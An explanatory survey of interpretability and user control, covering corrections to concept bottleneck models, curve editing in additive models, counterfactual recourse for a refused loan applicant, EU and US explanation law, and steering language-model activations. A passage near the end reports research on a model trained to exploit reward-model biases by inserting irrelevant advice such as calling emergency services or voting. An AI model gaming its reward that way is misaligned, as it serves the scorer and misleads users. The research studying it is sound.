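Even a true correction can make the output worse if the concept estimates carry hidden information, a problem called *concept leakage*. For example, a detector might give 0.6 for dots on harmless moles and 0.9 for dots on cancerous ones, so the second stage learns to treat 0.9 as a sign of cancer. If a doctor sees that a harmless mole does have dots and raises the estimate from 0.6 to 1, the correction pushes the model towards predicting cancer. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that severe leakage undermined corrections on one of its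 datasets. It also describes direct corrections as nearly infeasible in existing models that learn without concept labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a training method meant to limit leakage, and in its simulations accuracy rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected.

The number of corrections a user must make depends partly on the model's second stage, which predicts the answer from the concepts. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) replaced a weighted sum with a different predictor, and seven corrections then worked as well as 30 had on a set of bird pictures. Choosing which concepts to show the user matters for the same reason that a complexity budget does.

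Most of these results come from simulations in which a program replaces the model's estimates with the correct ones, which can overstate how well the method works. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from adding a single concept to the model's description of a picture. But the program picked the concept most typical of the correct label, and a user who needs the model would not already know that label.

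Tests with people have been less encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions and 104 others to play blackjack. Both groups had advice from concept bottleneck models. Seven of the 12 experts changed a concept at least once, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who were able to change them. People agreed with the models more, sometimes when they shouldn't have, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The effect on accuracy was similar whether people could change the concepts or only see them.

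With 12 experts, the skin study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The records of what people did are more informative. The researchers classed about half of the experts' changes, and two-thirds of the blackjack players', as adjustments rather than clear corrections, including cases where people were unsure or were trying out values to see what the model would do. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's label. A designer might therefore offer these sliders for exploring "what if?" questions, which can be useful even if few people use them to fix errors.

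Corrections probably work best when the user is the authority on the answer, as readers are on what they want to read. Furby and colleagues cite a study of a document recommender in which people edited the concepts describing their interests, and recommendation accuracy improved by 20–47%. Corrections are probably less reliable when a dermatologist is diagnosing a mole, because the dermatologist can be wrong.

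### Redrawing a curve

An additive model avoids the problem of carrying edits back from the explanation to the model, because its curves are both. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor for such models in which changing a curve changes the model's predictions. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how the user picks a feature, selects part of its curve and chooses an editing tool from a toolbar.

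In one example, a doctor wants the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87. If $f(a)$ is the contribution of age $a$ to the risk score, the straight line between those points is

$$f_{\text{new}}(a)=f(81)+\frac{a-81}{6}\bigl(f(87)-f(81)\bigr)$$

If the contribution is 0.4 at 81 and 1.0 at 87, every 84-year-old now gets 0.7, whatever the model had learned for that age. The editor shows how the edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history of edits, where the doctor can record the reason for each one or undo it.

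A model may predict poorly after a user edits it. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) offers a safer but more restrictive method. It searches the Rashomon set, a set of models that are about equally accurate, for the one closest to the user's request. In its example, the curve for blood pressure jumps near 60. A user asked for a curve without the jump, but no model in the set had that shape, and the closest one still had a small jump.

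A method that accepts only equally accurate models might reject a good correction, such as setting the asthma term to zero in the pneumonia model. The test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, so the edit could lower the model's test score while making it safer for an asthmatic who hasn't been treated. A doctor can use the score to see how much test accuracy an edit loses, but someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma has to decide whether the edit is right.

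Sometimes editing the existing curves isn't enough. Weld and Bansal suggest retraining the model with the missing information, such as whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist. The model could then learn that asthma raises the risk and treatment lowers it. A curve editor therefore needs a way for doctors to report missing information.

### Explanations that people cannot answer

Explanations may only annoy people if the product gives them no way to respond. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half saw the model's three most influential words highlighted. Some could give no feedback, some could correct or confirm the label, and some could name three words the model should use.

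In the first experiment, the model was right about 76% of the time. People who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted it less, while people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. Frustration was therefore highest, and trust lowest, among people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. But explanations did not do significantly more harm when people couldn't respond, so the results don't show that being unable to respond made explanations frustrating. People's comments suggest that explanations frustrated them because the highlighted words exposed how poor the model was, and trusting it less was a reasonable reaction to that.

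In the second experiment, where the model was right about 94% of the time, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration. But people who had to name important words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who saw no explanations and couldn't give feedback.

The EluciDebug trial couldn't separate the effects of explanations and word editing because it gave one group both and the other group neither. The later experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues help separate them. When they applied people's feedback to the weaker model, named words raised its accuracy to 86.2% on average and corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. Whether people had seen explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. This task was easy, though, and explanations might matter more where the user can't guess what the model relies on, as with the snow behind the wolves.

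Participants' feedback didn't change the model during the session, so the experiments can't show how people react when a correction works or is ignored. Pesenti and colleagues describe an earlier study by Honeycutt and colleagues in which letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy. Perhaps looking for errors makes people notice more of them.

Many participants also misunderstood when a model learns. In the first experiment, 53% of the people who could give no feedback still expected the model to get an email right after previously getting it wrong. One thought it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it, and apply it". A clerk who believes this has little reason to report an error, so the interface should show whether the model learns from corrections and when the next update will happen.

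## Telling people what they can change to get a different decision

A refused loan applicant usually can't correct the model, as a clerk can, and has to change their own finances instead. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. It gives the applicant recourse only if they can make that change and the lender will still approve the loan afterwards.

Suppose a small lender scores applicants with

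$$f=0.04\,I-0.10\,D+0.3\,Y-1.6$$

where $I$ is income and $D$ is debt, both in thousands of pounds, and $Y$ is years in the current job. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has been in her job for a year scores 1.6 − 1.0 + 0.3 − 1.6 = −0.7, so the lender refuses her.

### The cheapest change that flips the decision

A program can look for her best way to get approval by solving an optimisation problem:

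$$\min_{\delta}\; c(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\geq 0,\quad \delta\in A(x)$$

Here $x$ is her current application, $\delta$ is a change to it, and $c(\delta)$ is the money, time or effort the change would take. $A(x)$ is the set of changes she can make, which excludes, for example, growing younger or paying off more than she owes. Sometimes no change in the set is enough to get a different decision. If she earned £30,000, clearing her whole debt would only bring her score to −0.1, so advice about debt alone would not help her.

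She is 0.7 short, so dividing 0.7 by a feature's weight gives the change that would be enough on its own. (Features here are input variables.) To compare the options, suppose that £10,000 more income, £5,000 less debt and two more years in the job would be equally hard for her, and that doubling a change makes it four times as hard:

$$c(\delta)=\left(\frac{\Delta I}{10}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta D}{5}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta Y}{2}\right)^2$$

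| Change | Features changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £17,500 more | 1 | 3.06 |
| Pay off £7,000 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Stay in the job for another 2 years and 4 months | 1 | 1.36 |
| Stay another year and pay off £4,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Stay another 13 months, pay off £2,300 and earn £3,700 more | 3 | 0.64 |

The easiest plan changes all three features, while plans that change only one are at least twice as hard. This result depends on the formula used to measure difficulty. If doubling a change only made it twice as hard, some single change would always be among the easiest plans, provided she could make it large enough. The designer's guess about what is hard for her therefore affects both what the advice recommends and how long it is.

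The easiest change, or the shortest list of changes, may not be realistic. The easiest single change takes more than two years, which is too long for someone who needs a car next month. A pay rise of £17,500 is 44% of her salary, and few people get that without changing jobs. Some methods look for counterfactuals that resemble real applicants, even if they are further from her current position, but it isn't clear that people learn more from them. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, though players didn't have to make real changes such as earning more money.

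Anyone can check an option by hand with a formula this simple, but with a neural network, a program has to search for options. Some search methods don't guarantee that the change they find will reverse the decision, so the lender has to run the model on the changed application before sending the advice.

### What "pay off £7,000" leaves out

Suppose the lender writes only, "We would have approved your application if you had owed £3,000." This is true and short and gives her a definite target, but it leaves out the other routes in the table. She might already plan to stay in her job for another year, in which case she needs to pay off only £4,000, not £7,000.

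Changing one feature can also change another. If another year in the job brings a pay rise of £2,500, the rise adds 0.1 to her score, and she then needs to pay off only £3,000. The usual calculation changes one input and holds the rest fixed, so it would overstate the amount she needs to pay off by £1,000.

It can also understate the change needed. Suppose the lender tells her to earn £17,500 more, and she finds a new job that pays £57,500. Her years in the current job fall to zero, so her score is 2.3 − 1.0 + 0 − 1.6 = −0.3, and the lender refuses her again. She would need to earn £65,000 in the new job to be approved.

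She may also misjudge why the lender refused her. Say the average applicant earns £60,000, owes £8,000 and has been in the same job for five years, which gives a score of 1.5. The 2.2-point gap between this score and hers breaks down as follows:

| Feature | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 5 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Income | £60,000 | £40,000 | −0.8 |
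| Debt | £8,000 | £10,000 | −0.2 |

The letter mentions only her debt, although debt is the smallest part of the gap. Debt may be the easiest thing for her to change, but that doesn't make it the main reason for the refusal.

People often miss this difference. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025), 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, judged statements about explanations of medical predictions. For counterfactuals, 53% correctly judged a statement about how a change would affect the prediction, but only 39% recognised that a counterfactual didn't show how important the listed features were. Even so, 39% was the best result on that question among the four types of explanation studied. Across the study, people who read too much into an explanation were more confident than people who recognised its limits.

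Xuan and colleagues propose showing a feature attribution beside the counterfactual. In their example, cholesterol contributes most to a person's predicted risk of a heart attack, but the smallest sufficient change is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. The attribution keeps the person from concluding that cholesterol hardly matters, and the counterfactual shows that lowering it isn't the only way to reduce the risk. The researchers have not yet tested the pairing on users. For the loan applicant, one extra sentence might do: "Your short time in your job counted most against you, but paying off debt would also be enough."

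Finally, the lender may change the model while she is saving. If it lowers the constant in the formula from −1.6 to −1.8, her score after paying off £7,000 will be −0.2. The risk is greater for slower changes. Waiting another 2 years and 4 months was the cheapest single change in the table, but it gives the lender the most time to replace the model.

### The assumptions behind the advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that advice based on a few selected features is useful only under assumptions that designers easily overlook. One is that each suggested change corresponds to an action the person can take. An applicant told to "earn £17,500 more" still has to find a way to do so without making something else worse.

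Many methods also assume that training data can show how to compare changes in different features. They treat a change as small if it is small compared with how widely that feature varies among applicants. But the spread of incomes across a country is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a nurse on a fixed pay scale to earn more. The formula above has the same weakness, because the numbers 10, 5 and 2 came from a guess about her life.

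The advice also ignores how changing the features could affect the rest of her life. She might stay in a job that is making her ill because another year there would raise her score. The advice also assumes that the model stays the same over time, that increasing a helpful feature never lowers her score, and that the only outcomes are yes and no. A real lender might approve her at a score of 0 but charge her a much higher interest rate than someone who scores 1.

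Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in trying to fix this. Lenders give such explanations partly to respect people's freedom to run their own lives. But a lender would have to intrude on that freedom to choose advice that suits an applicant, by asking about her health, family and job prospects. Otherwise it has to guess. Either way, the lender gains power by choosing which of many true explanations she sees. It could, for instance, steer her towards paying off a rival's credit card when a different change would suit her better.

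Giving her every option would reduce that power, but it would also reveal the model. In this example, the three single changes are enough to reconstruct the whole rule. The lender will approve any change for which

$$\frac{\text{extra income}}{17.5}+\frac{\text{debt paid off}}{7}+\frac{\text{extra years}}{2.33}\geq 1$$

and anyone who knows her starting point can apply this to other applicants. A handful of options would reveal much less about a neural network, but lenders who treat their models as trade secrets have some reason to be wary.

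### Several options, real actions and a safety margin

Researchers have answered parts of this critique. A program can offer several different options and let the person choose, which avoids guessing what she finds easy. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) developed a method that favours varied counterfactuals over near-duplicates such as paying off £7,000, £7,050 or £7,100. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a loan study by Bove and colleagues in which people understood the system better with several counterfactuals than with one.

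Letting her choose matters because designers are poor judges of what people can change. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022), in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, asked people to choose between pairs of counterfactuals about heartburn, car accidents and loans. In the 49 usable questionnaires, people picked the option they considered more changeable in 402 of 637 choices. In the loan scenario, they did so in 111 of 196 choices, which was not a statistically significant preference. The researchers, who had designed the options, also tried to predict which one in each pair people would find more changeable, and they were right only 396 times out of 637. A lender working from an application form is unlikely to do much better.

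*Causal recourse* deals with the pay rise and the job move. Instead of choosing new feature values, the program chooses an action $a$ and uses a causal model to work out everything the action would change:

$$\min_{a}\; c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(x_{\text{after }a}\bigr)\geq 0$$

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue for this approach. It gives the applicant the £3,000 figure if a year in the job really brings a £2,500 rise. But somebody has to establish that causal link, and lending records alone may not be enough. If she stays the year, pays off £3,000 and gets no rise, her score is −0.1. A lender that isn't sure could give both figures: "After another year in your job, you would need to have paid off £4,000, or £3,000 if your income has risen by £2,500."

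*Robust recourse* guards against changes to the model. The program considers a set $\Theta$ of models the lender might plausibly use later, and looks for a change that satisfies all of them:

$$\min_{\delta\in A(x)}\; c(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\theta\in\Theta} f_\theta(x+\delta)\geq 0$$

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) proposed a method of this kind. If the constant might fall as far as −1.8, the robust advice is to pay off £9,000. She then pays an extra £2,000 for protection, which is unnecessary if the lender never changes the model. The extra payment also protects her only against changes the designer anticipated.

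A lender can provide this protection more cheaply by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. It could write, "If you owe no more than £3,000 by 1 June and nothing else in your application has got worse, we will approve it." The lender then bears the risk of its own model changes, although it would need exceptions for new evidence such as fraud. No optimisation method can give the applicant that assurance, because the lender decides whether to change the model.

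### What people do with one number, a range or a list of steps

Applicants rarely end up with exactly the figures in a counterfactual, so VanNostrand and colleagues compared explanations that give single values with ones that give ranges, in an experiment with 252 people recruited online in September 2023. Participants imagined they had been refused a loan and saw explanations of decisions by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model used four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term.

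Half of the groups saw a single target, such as an income of $854. The others saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model was certain to approve the loan if every feature was within its range. Each group saw this information in a table, in sentences or on number lines. Everyone then answered 12 questions about which change would help, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal.

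| Average result | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Times people chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely", out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The gap in correct answers is very large, but some of it comes from what the explanations contained. From a single point, no one can tell whether a slightly different application would succeed, so participants who were given one sometimes had to guess. This is still relevant to real applicants, who face the same uncertainty when they narrowly miss a target.

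Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the target, which is an unreliable method. In the loan example, an applicant who matches the target except that she owes £3,100 instead of £3,000 is very close to it, but she scores −0.01 and the lender refuses her. If she instead stays in her job for three more years and pays off nothing, she is far from the target but scores 0.2.

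For the plan to stay another year and pay off £4,000, the lender could write, "We will approve you if you earn at least £40,000, owe no more than £6,000 and have been in your job for at least two years." Every combination that meets all three conditions scores at least 0. Some combinations that don't meet all three would also be approved, so the lender should add that there are other ways to get approval.

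An upper limit can mislead people too. Someone given a range of $412 to $1,013 might fear that earning $1,100 would lead to a refusal. For some models it would, but the range may end at $1,013 only because the method couldn't guarantee approval above that. If the lender can verify that higher incomes would also be approved, "at least $412" is shorter and more useful.

The format of the explanation made no clear difference to how well people understood it. People answered the questions in about 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 minutes with sentences, so number lines may be a good choice where space allows.

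An applicant given a range still has to work out how to reach it. A directive explanation would add the steps: "Stay in your job and pay £335 a month off your debt for the next year." Participants in the 2024 study by Singh and colleagues generally preferred directives to counterfactuals when they compared the two directly. An earlier paper from the same group, *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), also found a significant preference for directives, though the preference depended on the person and on how feasible the steps seemed.

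These studies support offering steps as an option alongside the target. If the applicant can't spare £335 a month, she can use the £6,000 target to make her own plan, which she couldn't do from a directive alone. Nobody in any of these experiments paid off a debt or applied again, so the results can't show which form of advice gets more people a loan.

### What EU law requires a lender to explain

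A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

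The case was decided under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court ruled that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company can't refuse to give one because its system is complex.

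An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her values for each factor and other people's scores for comparison. The Court of Justice held that neither merely sending someone a complex formula nor describing every step of the calculation in detail meets the requirement. An explanation with too much detail can therefore be legally inadequate as well as hard to use. The judgment doesn't forbid adding the formula for people who want it.

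The Court said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The national court still has to judge each case, so this falls short of a general approval of counterfactual explanations. It also doesn't require the lender to pick changes that the person can make. For example, "You would have scored higher if you were 20 years older" might help to explain a decision, but the person can't act on it.

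The Court's main reason for the right was to let people express their view and contest the decision, and a list of achievable changes may not help them much with that. CK needed to know why the score she received contradicted the refusal, and the Court held that the agency had to explain the difference. The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" also makes it risky to send applicants an explanation of a simpler substitute model without checking that the substitute matches the real one.

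If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A lender worried that too many counterfactuals would reveal its rule can therefore raise this concern, but it can't decide on its own what to withhold.

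The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes using an AI system's output, as when a loan officer uses a credit score. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* says that people can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and it doesn't require advice on what to change.

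It is unclear whether applicants can already use Article 86. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm Cobalt, the postponement includes systems used to assess creditworthiness.

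As amended, *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Read literally, this means Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. Until a court or regulator resolves this, someone refused by a fully automated decision has a stronger legal basis under the GDPR.

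### What US lenders must tell people they refuse

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people who are refused credit to specific reasons. Lenders usually give these reasons in an *adverse-action notice*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. A second CFPB circular (2023) dealt with lenders that tick reasons on a sample form even when those reasons don't accurately describe the decision.

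The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, so articles that cite them as current guidance are out of date. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the withdrawal didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B. The regulation's official commentary, quoted by CDIA (a trade association for credit-reporting companies), directs lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

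Applicants may not learn from these reasons how to get a loan. The commentary allows a lender, for example, to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For the woman who scored −0.7, those are her short time in the job and her income. A notice giving these two reasons would describe the refusal fairly, but unless the lender added it, she would not learn that paying off £7,000 would have been enough.

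## Turning a language model's internals into controls

A refused loan applicant can change only the facts that go into a lender's model, but someone who runs an open language model can also change its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose a bank uses such a model to answer customers' questions, and the model's answers get shorter and vaguer when its activations indicate that a customer left school early. An interface could show the customer a bar labelled "education" and let her drag it to change those activations.

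Unlike a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary language model doesn't have a named slot for each concept it uses. To build controls for it, someone has to record its activations, find directions in them that carry information (called features here), label these features, choose a few to show, and connect each one to an operation that changes the model's behaviour. The model's size makes every step harder.

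### From activations to a slider

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers and lists of 5,120 numbers, so a 500-token conversation produces about 100 million numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

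If the designer already knows what to look for, the simplest method is to collect activations $h^+$ from texts that have the property and $h^-$ from texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

$$w=\text{mean}(h^+)-\text{mean}(h^-)$$

A *linear probe* learns a direction $\theta$ from the same labelled examples. It calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot h}}$$

and training adjusts $\theta$ until $p$ is close to 1 for, say, conversations with college graduates and close to 0 for the rest.

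Both methods only find properties that somebody has thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them,

$$h\approx b+\sum_f z_f\,w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_f$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training favours sums that come close to $h$ and use few features.

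*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Only about ten features were active at a typical token. Ten might fit a complexity budget, but the next token may activate a different ten. Reviewing a whole dictionary at a minute per feature would take more than 2,000 hours, and the dictionary might still lack some of the concepts the model represents.

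Developers usually have another language model read passages that activate a feature and write a short label for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) found that these labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas. A label can also fit only some of a feature's activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One feature involved when the model named the capital of Texas responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" describes what the feature does in that prompt, but someone who relied on the label elsewhere would also expect the feature to respond to text about Texan cooking.

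One idea can also be split over several features. Suppose four features represent "Texas" and contribute 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to an answer. A slider for the strongest feature controls only 40% of the effect. A user who sets that slider to zero and sees little change may wrongly conclude that Texas hardly matters to the answer.

The slider then has to change the activations. The usual operation is

$$h'=h+\alpha w$$

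Here $h$ is the model's activation for one token at one layer, $w$ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength set by the slider. The later layers receive $h'$ instead of $h$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation away from the concept.

Another option is to *clamp* a sparse-autoencoder feature, which means fixing it at a level $c$ whatever its current level. This amounts to

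$$h'=h+(c-z_f)\,w_f$$

so the push is large where the feature was absent and zero where it was already at $c$.

Both operations can affect other features. If $u$ is another feature's direction, also of length 1, adding $\alpha w$ changes the activation's score along $u$ by $\alpha(u\cdot w)$. If the overlap $u\cdot w$ is 0.25, adding 8 to the score for "college graduate" also adds 2 to the score for, say, "wealthy". Some overlap is unavoidable in a large dictionary, because a space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another.

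### Four sliders for a chatbot

TalkTuner avoids most of the labelling problem by starting with four properties that users can already name. Chen, Wu and colleagues built this interface for Llama 2 Chat 13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Beside the chat, it shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which probes read from the model's activations.

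The researchers had no suitable conversations with labelled users, so they had language models play the users in 13,900 invented conversations. To read an attribute, they appended an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and trained a probe on the activations at the last token. These reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate on invented conversations held out from training.

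The researchers also trained control probes on the end of the user's last message. These identified user attributes slightly less accurately than the reading probes, at 91% to 96%, but were better at controlling the chatbot's answers. For each attribute, the researchers asked the chatbot 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. They steered the chatbot to answer each question for two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the users. GPT-4 was right on 28 to 30 questions per attribute with the control probes and 24 to 28 with the reading probes.

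Guessing would have given about 15, so the controls worked. But the test couldn't show whether steering made the answers worse in other ways. For example, when the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot falsely claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

The dashboard shows only the most likely value for each attribute, with a confidence percentage, and users can open a menu to see the other values. Users can click an arrow to pin a value at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

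Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while asking for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, the dashboard without controls and the dashboard with controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

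Even a wrong estimate could explain an answer. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot's estimate of his gender was "female". The estimate correctly explained the suggestions, and he could see from it what to change.

Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. When one asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and said she was sad that the settings she needed didn't match her profile.

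Participants rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. However, five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its estimates were. That is risky, because a chatbot can correctly estimate someone's age and still give them a bad exercise plan.

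Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and the study didn't measure whether anyone ended up with a better plan or outfit. The study is good evidence that a few readable controls can help people find biases, but weak evidence that they help people get better advice. User studies are uncommon in this field. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% included a user study.

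The four bars also cover very little of what can affect an answer. Someone who sets all four correctly may assume that no other stereotypes remain, even though the interface has no bar for nationality, for example. When Chen and colleagues steered one attribute, they assumed that the model represents the four independently. If the directions overlap, raising "education" may also raise "socioeconomic status".

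### Tracing one answer through 30 million features

TalkTuner shows how strongly four properties are present, but not how the model uses them to reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace those intermediate steps with *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how features affect one another on the way to one output. They make a graph as follows:

1. Train a more readable replacement for part of the model. Theirs had 30 million features.
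2. Run the prompt through both, and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The graph copies the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.
3. Draw a link wherever one feature influences another, and delete the features and links that contribute little.
4. Group related features by hand and label each group.
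5. Change those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Researchers group features when one idea is split across several of them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

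This swap used the features as a control, but it was mainly useful as a test of their labels. If the "Texas" features had just happened to be active without affecting the answer, replacing them with "California" features would probably not have produced the capital of California.

The method takes a lot of work for each answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Anthropic wrote in a summary of the research that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If "a few" means three and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each success takes about 12 hours of work.

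Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

A graph can still lead to a useful control. The researchers examined a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The trained model gave odd advice, such as recommending that the user call the emergency services in the middle of an unrelated answer. In one conversation about law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations did this and 56% urged the user to vote. After the researchers suppressed a group of features linked to the biases, these rates fell to 6% and 0%.

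The links in a graph don't reliably show how much effect a control will have. The same model answered "chocolate" when someone asked for the best soup ingredient. According to the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and other routes contributed more. Yet pushing the bias features down was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

The tools have become easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws such graphs for popular open models, and an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. The original graphs left attention unexplained, and the site now also features a release from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team called "Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention". Better software saves programming time, but someone still has to judge what the features mean and which belong together. Lindsey and colleagues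 found the raw graphs of little use until they built a good interface for exploring them.

### A typed instruction often works better

Before building a slider, the bank should check whether a sentence in the prompt would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, using two small Gemma 2 models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They tested how well each method got the models to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated requests.

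A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the request ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the request therefore scores 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most methods detect a concept in text, measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). These are averages over both models:

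| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
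| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

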